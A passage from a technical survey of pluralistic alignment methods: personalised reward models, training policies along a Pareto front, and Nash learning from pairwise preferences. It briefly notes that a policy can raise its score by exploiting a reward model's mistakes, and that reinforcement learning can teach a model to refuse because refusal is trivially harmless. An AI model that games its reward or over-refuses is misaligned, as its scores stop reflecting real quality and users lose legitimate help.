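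PAL represents each response as a point in a learned space and each person as an ideal point, which is a weighted average of a few prototypes. People tend to prefer the response closer to their ideal point. When the researchers added colour filters to a set of images and simulated two groups who liked different filters, PAL correctly predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a single reward. On real judgements of Reddit summaries, its accuracy for annotators in the training data was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten.

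*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the weighted-sum formula directly. It adds a few output scores to a frozen reward model and gives each user non-negative weights that add up to one. The table shows its reported accuracy for new users.

| Test | Comparisons per new user | Single reward | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
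| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

None of these results is strong evidence that the assumption holds for real people. The PersonalLLM users were simulated, with each user's preferences defined as a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, so they fitted the formula by construction. The Reddit test had only 20 new users, and the gap shrank to 2.4 points when the researchers trained on 150 comparisons per existing user instead of 100.

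Eldagla and colleagues found an error in LoRe's released code that casts doubt on the PRISM result, a ten-point gain from about four comparisons. The code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, so the rejected responses appeared with brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the rejected response from its formatting alone. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting, accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe started from. The LoRe team told them that the error had affected the published figures.

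Eldagla and colleagues then tested personal weights more carefully. Their method splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal adjustment, which can be positive or negative. Negative weights let one person reward what another penalises. On simulated users with opposing tastes and only one shared score, this version predicted 89.0% of choices, compared with 50.9% for LoRe.

They applied it to 200 English-speaking annotators from Community Alignment, who had typically made about 225 comparisons. The method was three percentage points more accurate than the original reward model, but the whole gain came from the shared weights. Removing every personal adjustment changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The adjustments didn't improve accuracy even for annotators with at least 250 comparisons. For 60 new users, the shared weights alone predicted 66.6% of choices. Adapting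 to the user lowered this to 65.4% after five comparisons and 66.1% after 50. Personal weights didn't help on PRISM either.

A method that can't detect personal preferences would give the same result, so the researchers checked that theirs could. When they added opposing artificial preferences to PRISM's real responses, with 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method would therefore probably have detected strong, consistent differences along a single direction. It might have missed weaker differences, and it would have missed any that the frozen features fail to capture. Those features came from a reward model trained to give everyone one score, and such training does little to encourage features that capture how people differ.

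*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents each user's preferences as a distribution that narrows as more comparisons come in, and gives uncertain reward estimates less influence in training. A new user's weights come from a single pass through the network, with no further training. Lee and colleagues report higher accuracy than PAL, LoRe and an unpersonalised reward on the three datasets that LoRe used, for both existing and new users. Labelled comparisons may not be the best source of information about a user's preferences, though. On recommendation tasks, *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) matched the best of four such methods with a ranking model that needed no labelled comparisons from the user. It measured success by word overlap with a reference text, which is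 only a rough guide to what someone would prefer.

### Whether several scores predict choices better

Separate scores have clearly helped where researchers built the disagreement into the data. On real choices, the more careful tests found little or no gain over a well-fitted single score. People may still disagree, since the shared weights mispredicted a third of choices in Community Alignment, and those errors could come from careless votes, personal preferences the method missed, or both.

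The data may also contain less disagreement than the population does. Chen and colleagues attribute this to strict instructions, which lead annotators to apply the developer's criteria instead of their own. In the training set of Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of image preferences, different people gave conflicting answers on only 701 of 12,487 pairs. This explanation fits Community Alignment less well because its responses were deliberately varied.

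Extra criteria may add little because they overlap. Eldagla and colleagues measured eleven named concepts in a reward model's features and found only about three and a half independent directions among them. The directions for safety and values were almost identical. The labels were also unreliable. When two language models wrote examples of repetitive and non-repetitive text from the same instructions, the resulting directions partly opposed each other.

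Learned scores don't require a designer to choose labels, but they may not correspond to anything people would recognise. A model with scores a and b and weights 0.8 and 0.2 makes the same predictions as one with scores a + b and a − b and weights 0.5 and 0.3. Both models fit any set of comparisons equally well, so a developer who wants to show users what they are trading off needs criteria with an independent meaning. Named scores can therefore be worth having even if they predict no better.

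A larger model may also handle mixed preferences without separate scores. In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained scalar reward models on five datasets with different standards, including helpfulness, harmlessness and summary quality. At 1.4 billion parameters, a model trained on the mixture did worse on every dataset than a model trained on that dataset alone. At seven billion, the model trained on the mixture did better than the single-dataset models on three datasets and trailed them by less on the other two. A 13-billion-parameter model was not much more accurate than the seven-billion one.

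Mixing the datasets hurt calibration more than accuracy. Zeng and colleagues grouped predictions by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Mixing generally widened this gap, even when the model picked the right response as often as before. Their method, MORE, keeps a single reward but reweights the datasets at each training step so that their conflicting effects on the final layer cancel as far as possible. For the seven-billion-parameter model, it reduced the calibration error on helpfulness and harmlessness from 0.028 to 0.014, with almost no change in accuracy. The team also used reward models trained with and without MORE to select training examples for a chatbot. GPT-4 preferred the MORE version's answers 45% of the time and the other version's 32%.

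These datasets differ in their prompts as well as their standards. A larger model can learn to recognise a request for a summary and apply the summary annotators' standard, much as ArmoRM's gating layer changes its weights with the prompt. When two people disagree about the same response to the same prompt, the text doesn't show whose standard to apply, so a larger scalar model still has to give the response one score for both of them.

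## Training policies along a Pareto front

Once each criterion has its own score, a developer can train a range of policies that trade the criteria off differently, ideally covering the whole Pareto front. Most methods search for these policies by maximising a weighted sum of the scores. Whether maximising a weighted sum can find the whole front depends on whether the developer cares about each response or only about a policy's average scores.

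### What a weighted sum can reach

Suppose annotators score three of the loan responses from 0 to 10 on protecting the user's savings and on helping the father. B (refuse) scores (10, 0), D (lend the whole sum) scores (0, 10), and A (lend a little) scores (4, 4). None of them dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front of single responses. No weighted sum puts A first, however. With a weight of w on savings and 1 − w on helping the father, B gets 10w and D gets 10(1 − w), so at least one of them always gets 5 or more, while A always gets 4.

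A policy that gives B half the time and D the other half averages (5, 5), which is better than A on both criteria. So if only averages matter, A isn't on the front, and it doesn't matter that the weighted sum never selects it.

The same reasoning applies to any set of responses. If two policies are available, so is every mixture of them, and a mixture's average scores lie on the straight line between theirs, so the achievable averages form a convex set, which has no dents. At any point on the edge of a convex set, we can draw a straight line that keeps the whole set on one side, and the slope of that line gives weights for which the point is best. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) relies on this result in training a single policy that takes the weights as an input. Harsanyi's weighted sum of people's utilities relies on the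 same geometry.

However, each user sees a single response, not the average. Under the even mixture, half the users get advice that scores 0 for protecting their savings, and the other half get advice that does nothing for the father. A deterministic policy can produce the same split if it advises refusing the loan on half of all similar prompts and lending everything on the rest. If every response must score at least 3 on both criteria, only A qualifies, and no weighted sum will select it.

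### Max-min and Chebyshev rules

One alternative is to judge a response by its worst score, and choose the response that maximises

minₖ rₖ(x, y),

where rₖ is the score on criterion k. A gets 4 under this max-min rule, while B and D get 0. For policies, the result depends on when the averaging happens. Maximising the lower of the two average scores leads back to the even mixture, which gets 5. Maximising the average of each response's lower score leads to A. A developer who wants every response to be acceptable needs the latter version. The rule can also protect groups of people instead of criteria.

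The weighted Chebyshev rule, also spelled Tchebycheff, measures how far each score falls short of an ideal point z and minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

maxₖ wₖ (zₖ − rₖ(x, y)).

With z = (10, 10) and equal weights of 0.5, A's largest weighted shortfall is 3, and B's and D's are 5. The rule picks A for any savings weight between 0.375 and 0.625. It can pick any response r on the front, provided the ideal point is better than r on every criterion. Setting each weight proportional to 1/(zₖ − rₖ) makes all of r's weighted shortfalls equal. A rival could then have a smaller maximum only by beating r on every criterion. The rule can still tie a response with one that dominates it. For example, a new response scoring (4, 6) would have the same largest weighted shortfall as A under equal weights, so developers usually add a small weighted sum to break such ties.

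These rules place stricter requirements on the scores than a weighted sum does. Comparisons don't determine each score's zero point, and moving it can change which response the max-min rule picks, as with the utilities of different groups. The Chebyshev rule avoids this problem if the ideal point consists of the best available scores for the same prompt, but the scores must still share a common unit.

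### Ties, the penalty and uneven spacing

Even when a weighted sum can reach every point on the front, the weights may not determine which point training reaches. In the example, equal weights give B, D and every mixture of them a total of 5, so policies averaging (5, 5), (8, 2) and (10, 0) all score the same. At any other weighting, the best policy gives B every time or D every time.

The penalty for moving away from the reference model removes these ties because it gives each weighting exactly one best policy. The table shows that policy when β = 1 and the reference model produces all three responses equally often.

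| Weight on savings | B | D | A | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 42% | 16% | (4.8, 4.8) |
| 0.6 | 79% | 11% | 11% | (8.3, 1.5) |
| 0.7 | 94% | 2% | 5% | (9.5, 0.4) |
| 0.8 | 98% | 0.2% | 2% | (9.9, 0.1) |

With equal weights, the policy falls slightly short of (5, 5) because it still sometimes gives A. It is on the front only if staying close to the reference model also counts as a benefit. Weakening the penalty makes the switch between B and D more abrupt. At β = 10, raising the savings weight from 0.50 to 0.51 makes B seven times as likely as D.

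The table also shows why evenly spaced weights can produce unevenly spaced policies. Moving the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 covers about two-thirds of the distance from the middle of the front to its end, so the policies for all higher weights fall in the last third. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) corrects for this by choosing weights that space the policies evenly along the front. In the example, five evenly spaced policies would need savings weights of about 0, 0.435, 0.5, 0.565 and 1.

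A developer doesn't know the shape of the front in advance, so SURF estimates it during training. It starts with evenly spaced weights, trains the policies for a while, and measures the distances between neighbouring policies' scores. It then shifts the weights towards the large gaps and continues training the existing policies. Jiang and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts with a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters, using one reward model for quality and another for factual accuracy. With the same training budget, SURF reduced the variation in the gaps (their standard deviation divided by their mean) from 0.65 to 0.30. Hypervolume, a measure of how much of the space of scores a front covers, rose only from 3.76 to 4.03, with standard deviations above 0.3.

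SURF's convergence proof covers two objectives combined by a weighted sum, though the method also improved spacing with Chebyshev weights on two artificial problems with non-convex fronts. Even spacing depends on the units of each reward, so doubling the scale of one reward would change which policies SURF chose.

### When developers choose the weights

The simplest way to trace a Pareto front is to run ordinary RLHF once for each weighting of the criteria. With weights in steps of 0.1, this requires 11 models for two criteria, 66 for three, and 1,001 for five. Other methods train fewer models or use less compute for each one.

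| Method | Models for two criteria | Models for three criteria | Weights chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for each weighting | 11 | 66 | Before training |
| Preference loss for each weighting | 11 | 66 | Before training |
| Averaging parameters | 2 | 3 | After training |
| Putting target scores in the prompt | 1 | 1 | At each request |
| Combining models' predictions | 2 | 3 | At each request |

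Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, made each model cheaper by extending direct preference optimisation to several objectives. Their method, MODPO, needs comparisons on one criterion, say helpfulness, and a reward model for the other, say harmlessness. If the weights are w and 1 − w, the best policy satisfies

w · r_help + (1 − w) · r_harm = (1/β) log(π/π_ref) + a constant for each prompt.

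Solving this for r_help and substituting the result into the Bradley–Terry penalty gives a loss that trains the policy directly on the helpfulness comparisons:

−log σ( (1/w) · [ (1/β) Δ log(π/π_ref) − (1 − w) Δr_harm ] ),

where Δ means the chosen response's value minus the rejected one's. The last term adjusts for harmlessness. Suppose 80% of annotators find one response more helpful, a reward gap of 1.39, but it scores 2 points lower for harmlessness. With equal weights, the target for (1/β) Δ log(π/π_ref) is 0.5 × 1.39 − 0.5 × 2 ≈ −0.31. The policy therefore learns to make the more helpful response less likely than the reference model did.

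Training one model with MODPO took 4.0 GPU hours on a safety task, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning. In tests with simulated labels, MODPO's front was at least as good overall, although reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because models trained with reinforcement learning can easily learn to refuse, which is trivially harmless. But MODPO still needs a new model for each weighting, so the compute it needs grows just as quickly with the number of criteria.

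### Averaging the parameters of trained models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one model for each objective and averaged the models' parameters:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λ_Nθ_N.

Here θₖ contains all the parameters of the model trained on objective k, and the λs are non-negative and sum to one. Changing the trade-off only requires computing a new average, which gives a single model that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals.

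It is surprising that this works at all, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Two networks can compute exactly the same function with their internal units in a different order, and averaging their parameters would usually produce nonsense. Fine-tuned models mostly avoid this if they start from the same pretrained model and don't move far from it. Rame and colleagues state the condition they rely on as

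Rₖ(Σ λᵢθᵢ) ≥ Σ λᵢ Rₖ(θᵢ) for every objective k,

where Rₖ(θ) is the average reward on objective k of the model with parameters θ. If a model trained for helpfulness scores 8 for helpfulness and one trained for safety scores 4, their equal average must score at least 6. The condition held in their experiments, but it fails for networks trained from scratch.

An averaged model can meet this condition without being on the front. Rame and colleagues prove that averages are approximately optimal, but only for a simplified case with quadratic rewards and models that stay close together. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that with the usual penalty, the best policy for a given weighting may not correspond to any average of the parameters.

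Averaging came close to retraining in one study but did much worse in another. Rame and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise text and measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower was better. On news articles, averaging scored 0.367 and retraining for each weighting scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, averaging was slightly ahead, at 1.176 against 1.186, which is a good result for two training runs. In the SURF experiment, where a higher hypervolume is better, averaging scored 0.75, compared with 3.76 for retraining with even weights. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the smaller model and limited training may explain the poor result. A developer would therefore have to test the averages before offering them to users.

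### One model for every weighting

In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned only one language model. They scored each response in a dataset with several reward models, added the scores to the prompt, and trained the language model to reproduce the response. The developer can then write the desired scores in a new prompt, and the model generates a response to match.

Few responses in an ordinary dataset score well on every criterion, so the model has few training examples near the front. Yang and colleagues therefore had it generate new responses, prompting it for the maximum score on all criteria but one and a random score on the remaining one. They discarded responses that fell below a threshold on every criterion and trained on the rest. This took about 10% of the GPU hours needed to run reinforcement learning for each weighting.

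Users specify weights, which the system translates into target scores. With two criteria, it requests the maximum score on any criterion with a weight of at least 0.5. If the other criterion has a weight of 0.3, it requests a score 60% of the way from the lowest to the highest in the data. This rule comes from an assumed shape for the front, with an adjustment so that the targets respond to the weights. A weight of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean the policy will give up 0.3 points of one score for 0.7 of the other. The model may also be unable to reach both targets at once.

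### Combining policies as they write

Shi and colleagues keep a separate model for each objective and combine their predictions while generating a response. They start from the exact solution for a policy trained on reward rₖ, which is proportional to π_ref · exp(βrₖ). Raising each policy to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives

π₁^(w₁) · π₂^(w₂) · … · π_N^(w_N) ∝ π_ref · exp(β(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_Nr_N)),

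because the weights add up to one. The right-hand side is exactly the policy that training on the weighted reward would produce, so for whole responses no further training is needed.

Language models generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and applying the formula to each token is only an approximation. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to use either of two openings. One leads equally often to B or D, and the other leads to a new compromise scoring (6, 6). At β = 1, the savings policy uses the first opening 96% of the time because it might lead to B, and the father's policy does the same because it might lead to D. Combining the two policies token by token also gives 96%. The best policy for equal weights would use that opening only 27% of the time, because neither B nor D is good on both criteria.

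In tests on Llama 2 with three equally weighted objectives, the method achieved 12.8% more reward on average than parameter averaging. Retraining was better at balancing harmlessness and humour. The combined models can differ in size but must share a token vocabulary, and the developer has to run all of them at once.

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, train the policies to work together. Their method is named PRISM, like the unrelated dataset of participants' ratings. It has one positive policy for each reward and a shared negative policy that learns to produce responses that fail on any of them. To choose the next token, it adds up the positive policies' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and subtracts those of the negative policy:

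z = α₁z₁ + … + α_Nz_N − γz₋, with α₁ + … + α_N − γ = 1.

All the policies share one network and differ in a short learned prefix, so the system can run them in parallel. The system also generates its training responses from the combined policy, which reduces the mismatch between training and use.

On a science test with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, PRISM scored 62.7, and the best method that combined rewards scored 45.0. However, this score counts use of the required format as well as correct answers. On the harder half of the test, PRISM's format compliance was 81%, compared with 28% for the best alternative, while its accuracy was only two points higher. With a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, PRISM's overall gain was 0.6 points. Liang and colleagues report a gain of 8.0 points with a smaller Qwen model, but the component scores in their results table imply a gain of about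 2.6.

PRISM's results on usefulness and harmlessness are more relevant to conflicting preferences. Its average score was higher than the best alternative's on all three sets of prompts, by 0.15, 0.12 and 0.04 points. Mixing policies therefore seems at least as good as mixing rewards in these tests, and it lets developers change the weights later. However, most of the large improvement came from teaching a small model to follow a format.

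### Keeping one reward from drowning out another

Methods that do combine rewards have a practical problem with scales. Group relative policy optimisation subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that this can discard information when the reward is a sum. Suppose two responses are each scored on two pass-or-fail tests. If the first fails both and the second passes one, their normalised rewards are −0.71 and 0.71. These values are the same if the second passes both, so passing the extra test makes no difference.

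Their solution is to normalise each reward separately before adding them up. The response that passes both tests then gets 1.41 instead of 0.71. The method also helps when one reward varies much more than the others, and *Decomposer* (2026), which turns written music into programs, adopted it for this reason. In mathematics training that rewarded both correct answers and short reasoning, the method raised accuracy on a competition test by up to 6.3% compared with ordinary normalisation.

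Separate normalisation has the same drawback as standardising scores over a reference set, except that the effect changes from one group of responses to the next. If one response scores 5 for helpfulness and 0.50 for safety, and another scores 1 and 0.51, both total zero after normalisation. The trade-off between the criteria therefore depends on which responses the model happened to sample, not only on the developer's weights. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the method improved tool use but did no better than a plain sum on usefulness and harmlessness.

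Liu and colleagues also found that changing the weights often failed to change behaviour when one objective was much easier than another, because the model kept optimising the easy one. They got better results by counting the easy reward only when the response passed a threshold on the hard objective. For example, a response might earn credit for brevity only if its answer was correct. This replaces the weighted sum with a rule that comes closer to giving correctness strict priority.

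### Learning the rewards and policies together

Most of these methods start with finished reward models, which can become unreliable when a policy produces responses unlike those in their training data. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) alternates between learning rewards and learning policies. It trains a separate reward model on each teacher's comparisons of pairs of short behaviours, then trains a population of policies on different weighted sums of these rewards. Whenever the reward models change, it recalculates the rewards for all stored experience so that the policies don't learn from outdated scores.

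The experiments used simulated robots and a lunar lander, not language models. Most of the teachers were programs that applied known rewards, such as one for speed and another for saving energy. On a hopping robot, the front's hypervolume was 3.67 million, compared with 2.27 million for an earlier method that pooled the teachers' feedback. On the other three tasks, the two methods were within a standard deviation of each other, and the earlier method had a higher average on two.

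Adikari and colleagues also compared each teacher's return under the best policy for that teacher. This is a sensible test if everyone can have their own policy. It barely tests compromise, because one fast policy and one economical policy would score well even if no policy in between worked. It also favours a set of six policies over rival methods that produced only one. In a small trial with human feedback, two of the researchers acted as the teachers and made 200 comparisons each. The trial shows that the procedure can run on human judgements, but not how well it would serve people who don't know the method.

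Besides separate teachers, another reason to learn a set of policies is that annotators may be allowed to answer "incomparable", as in the method of Drago and colleagues. The annotators' comparisons can then rule out dominated policies but can't select one policy on the front.

### How researchers measure a front

Hypervolume is the area (or volume, with three or more objectives) between the front and a reference point that is worse than every point on the front. Suppose three policies score (8, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 8), and the reference point is (0, 0). Each policy dominates a rectangle, and the three overlapping rectangles cover an area of 37. Improving any policy increases the area, and so does adding a policy that fills a gap.

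Hypervolume depends on the reference point. Measured from (0, 0), a pair of extreme policies scoring (9, 1) and (1, 9) covers an area of 17, while a single compromise scoring (4, 4) covers 16. Moving the reference point to (1, 1) reduces the pair's area to 0 and the compromise's to 9, which reverses the ranking. Hypervolumes from different studies aren't comparable unless the rewards, scales and reference points match. Policies that nobody would choose also increase the hypervolume if they extend the front.

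A more serious limitation is that the scores usually come from other models. Rame and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues all used reward models to judge summaries or chatbot responses. In one of their experiments, Zhou and colleagues evaluated policies with the same reward models they had used in training. Such scores can measure how well a method maximises the given rewards, and they allow a fair comparison between averaging parameters and retraining. But a policy can score higher by exploiting a reward model's mistakes. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that higher rewards alone don't establish that a method is better, and they checked whether sample responses had drifted far from the reference model's.

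Better judges would not settle whether the weights represent real people, because in most of these language-model experiments the researchers tried a range of weights and plotted the results. Zhou and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation and the assumption that preferences combine linearly among their limitations. To test whether the front serves people who disagree, researchers could let them choose their own trade-offs and then ask whether they prefer the resulting responses to those of a single well-trained policy.

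### Choosing a point on the front

Rame and colleagues argue that people should choose the trade-off after training, when they can see the options, rather than have engineers fix it in advance. The uneven spacing in the loan example supports this. Moving a slider from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise how often the policy recommends refusal from 42% to 79%, though the user might expect only slightly more concern for their savings. Sample responses from several points on the front would be a better guide than the weights.

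Letting users choose works best when the consequences fall mainly on them, as with the length or tone of an answer. Harmlessness often protects other people, so a developer who offers a choice between helpfulness and harmlessness still has to decide how much harmlessness users can give up. Some systems also have to behave the same way for everyone, so two teachers who share one robot can't each pick their favourite policy from the set.

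The front rules out policies that could be improved on every criterion. For the policies that remain, it shows only how much one criterion loses when another gains. In the original example without the penalty, moving from (5, 5) to (8, 2) gains three points of protection for the user's savings and loses three points of help for the father, and someone has to decide whether that is worth it.

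## Learning from pairwise preferences without a reward score

A fitted reward, a weighted sum and a max-min rule all require a score for each response. Developers can avoid scoring by training a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the share of annotators who prefer the first. Its predictions don't have to fit a common scale, so it can reproduce the earlier Condorcet cycle, in which two-thirds prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Because this leaves the policy with no score to maximise, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed seeking a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time on average against those of any other policy.

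### A game between two policies

To compare two policies, we can draw one response from each and ask which one a randomly chosen annotator prefers. P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that π's response wins, with identical responses counting as half a win. Munos and colleagues look for the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

Pairwise preferences can define a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison. No policy can guarantee a win probability above one half, because the opponent can always copy it. A theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928 implies that some policy guarantees one half against any opponent. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

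For one prompt and a finite set of responses, the solution is a voting rule called a maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras described in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed in the 1980s. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues for using it to train language models. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), researchers also call the solution a von Neumann winner.

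In the cycle of two-thirds majorities, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability of 1/3. Against an opponent who always answers A, this policy wins with probability 1/2 when it also answers A, 1/3 when it answers B and 2/3 when it answers C, for an average of 1/2. It also averages 1/2 against B and against C. Any other mixture wins less than half of its comparisons against at least one of the three responses. For example, a policy that answers A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each, wins only 46% of comparisons against C.

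In the 60/40 electorate, where a fitted reward ranked B first, A wins 60% of the vote against each rival. A policy that always answers A therefore beats every other policy, so the maximal lottery puts all its probability on A, even though 40% of annotators rank A last.

A response's probability in a mixture can differ from the share of annotators who favour it. Suppose 40% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, 20% rank them B, C, A, and 40% rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 80% to 20%, B beats C by 60% to 40%, and C beats A by 60% to 40%. In a three-way cycle like this, each response's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. C therefore gets 60%, and A and B get 20% each, even though 40% of annotators rank A first and 40% rank C first.

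### When the solution mixes responses

Liu and colleagues showed that a reward can represent majority preferences only if they contain no cycle. They also showed that the solution to Nash learning mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, assuming that no two responses tie and the policy can move any distance from the reference model.

A solution that always gives the same response must give a Condorcet winner, because if a majority preferred some other response, an opponent could win by always giving that one. Conversely, if a Condorcet winner exists, always giving it beats any policy that sometimes gives something else. A solution that mixes responses must include at least three, because with only two, the policy would do better by dropping the one that loses to the other.

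A cycle doesn't always cause mixing. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, so the solution always gives the fourth response.

They also prove that Condorcet winners become rare as the number of responses, n, grows. With three annotators, the probability that one exists falls roughly as 1/√n, and with many annotators it falls almost as fast as 1/n. They conclude that Nash learning will usually mix responses and so preserve minority preferences.

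This conclusion has the same weakness as their result about cycles. In their model of how annotators rank responses, a small panel can lack a Condorcet winner by chance even when the whole population has one. The mixture would then depend on which annotators the developer hired, and with enough annotators, the same method would select a single response.

### Training the policy

As in ordinary RLHF, developers add a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The first player now maximises

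P(π ≻ π′) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + (1/β) · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref),

and the second player minimises it. The game has a single equilibrium π*, which satisfies

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(β P(y ≻ π* | x)).

This is the formula for a policy trained on a reward, with the reward replaced by the response's win rate against the policy's own output. The result changes in the 60/40 electorate because B's lead in Borda score came from its large margin over C, which stops counting as the policy stops producing C. If the reference model produces all three responses equally often, the equilibrium policy at β = 10 produces A 64% of the time, B 31% and C 5%. At β = 50, it produces A 99% of the time.

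Each training step follows the same sequence:

1. The current policy writes a response to a prompt, and an opponent policy writes another.
2. The preference model estimates the probability that the first response wins.
3. The developer uses that probability, minus the penalty, as the reward for updating the policy.

Choosing the opponent is the difficult part. If the policy always trains against its latest version, it can cycle. Suppose C beats A, B beats C, and A beats B. A policy that mostly writes A then learns to write C, then B, and then A again. In many methods for solving games, only the average of all past policies converges, and using that average would mean storing many copies of a language model.

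Munos and colleagues' main algorithm, Nash-MD, uses an opponent partway between the current policy and the reference model. They prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium, assuming the algorithm can adjust each response's probability directly. A second version, Nash-EMA, uses an opponent whose parameters are a moving average of past ones. The method is more complicated than maximising a reward, both in theory and in practice, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that it needs careful, conservative updates.

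Later variants simplify the update. Self-play preference optimisation samples several responses, estimates how often each would beat the current policy, and raises the probability of those with high win rates. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that a related method converges quickly without a regularisation penalty if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. That condition is unlikely to hold for a language model, because most of the strings it could write are nonsense.

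### Preference models that can represent cycles

The most direct preference model takes both responses as input together, so comparing every pair among K candidates takes about K² runs. The General Preference Model needs less computation because it processes each response once, turning it into a vector (a list of numbers). A fixed formula then compares the vectors.

With two numbers per response, we can picture the responses as points on a circle. A response beats any other that lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Its log-odds of winning are λ sin(θ), where θ is the anticlockwise angle from it to the other response and λ sets the strength of the preference. Placing A, B and C a third of a turn apart with λ = 0.8 reproduces the cycle of two-thirds majorities.

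But no other point on the circle can beat all three, because they don't fit within half a turn. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that longer vectors help, but that for any fixed length, some cycle leaves no room for a response that beats all its members. Their solution adds an ordinary reward to the circular part:

log-odds of y over y′ = r(y) − r(y′) + c(y, y′),

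where c can represent cycles. A response with a high enough reward beats every member of a cycle, however complicated.

This separation also applies to preferences without a cycle. In the earlier example with 60% majorities for A over B, B over C and A over C, all three log-odds are 0.41. Averaging each response's log-odds against all three responses, itself included, gives rewards of 0.27, 0 and −0.27. Subtracting the reward differences from the log-odds leaves 0.14 in favour of A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is a small cycle. The cyclic part can therefore correct the gaps between rewards in a ranking as well as represent circular majorities.

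Huang and colleagues trained three kinds of model on the same data and measured how often each picked the right answer out of four on RewardBench 2. For the last two kinds, the table shows the higher of the scores from two vector lengths.

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Reward plus cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

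These gains are small, and some simplified versions of the larger model outscored the full version. Huang and colleagues emphasise the improvement on questions with several equally correct answers. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/102, so the improvement over Bradley–Terry is two questions for Gemma and one for Llama.

The gain was larger when they used the preference models to train a policy. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the win rate rose from 40.9% with a Bradley–Terry reward to 46.8%. But the better result also used a new training schedule that favoured the ranking over the cyclic part. The first round ignored the cyclic part, and the third gave it 42% of its normal weight and the ranking 158%. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that representing cycles matters.

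The preferences of an AI judge of summaries also nearly fit a single scale. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) found that only 1.4% of triples were cyclic for a judge that reads both responses together. The best Bradley–Terry fit differed from the judge's predicted probabilities by an average of 3.1 percentage points.

### How much average utility a method can lose

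A stronger argument for Nash learning comes from distortion, which is based on the ratio between the average utility of the best policy and that of the policy a method trains. If the best policy would average 0.6 and the trained policy averages 0.3, the ratio is 2. A method's distortion is the highest such ratio over all possible populations, so lower is better and 1 is perfect.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses response y over z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))). The sharpness η measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. (The paper calls it β, but it is unrelated to the β that controls policy training.) Someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 88% of the time at η = 2 and almost always at η = 10.

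Some loss is unavoidable if each person gives only one comparison. Take η = 10 and suppose 9% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 91% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.02. The minority nearly always votes for A, and the majority votes against it only slightly more than half the time, so every contest splits almost exactly 50–50. A's average value is 0.09, about five times the others' 0.018, but no one can tell from the votes which response is A. With many responses, a method can do little better than guess, and its distortion approaches 5. In general, this unavoidable distortion is about η/2 for large η.

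Nash learning achieves this limit. Write U for average utility. Because the logistic curve is steepest in the middle, where its slope is 1/4, any two policies satisfy

P(π ≻ π′) − ½ ≤ (η/4) · U(π) − (σ(η) − ½) · U(π′).

Let π be the Nash policy and π′ the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against any rival, so the left side can't be negative. Rearranging gives

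U(π′)/U(π) ≤ (η/4)/(σ(η) − ½),

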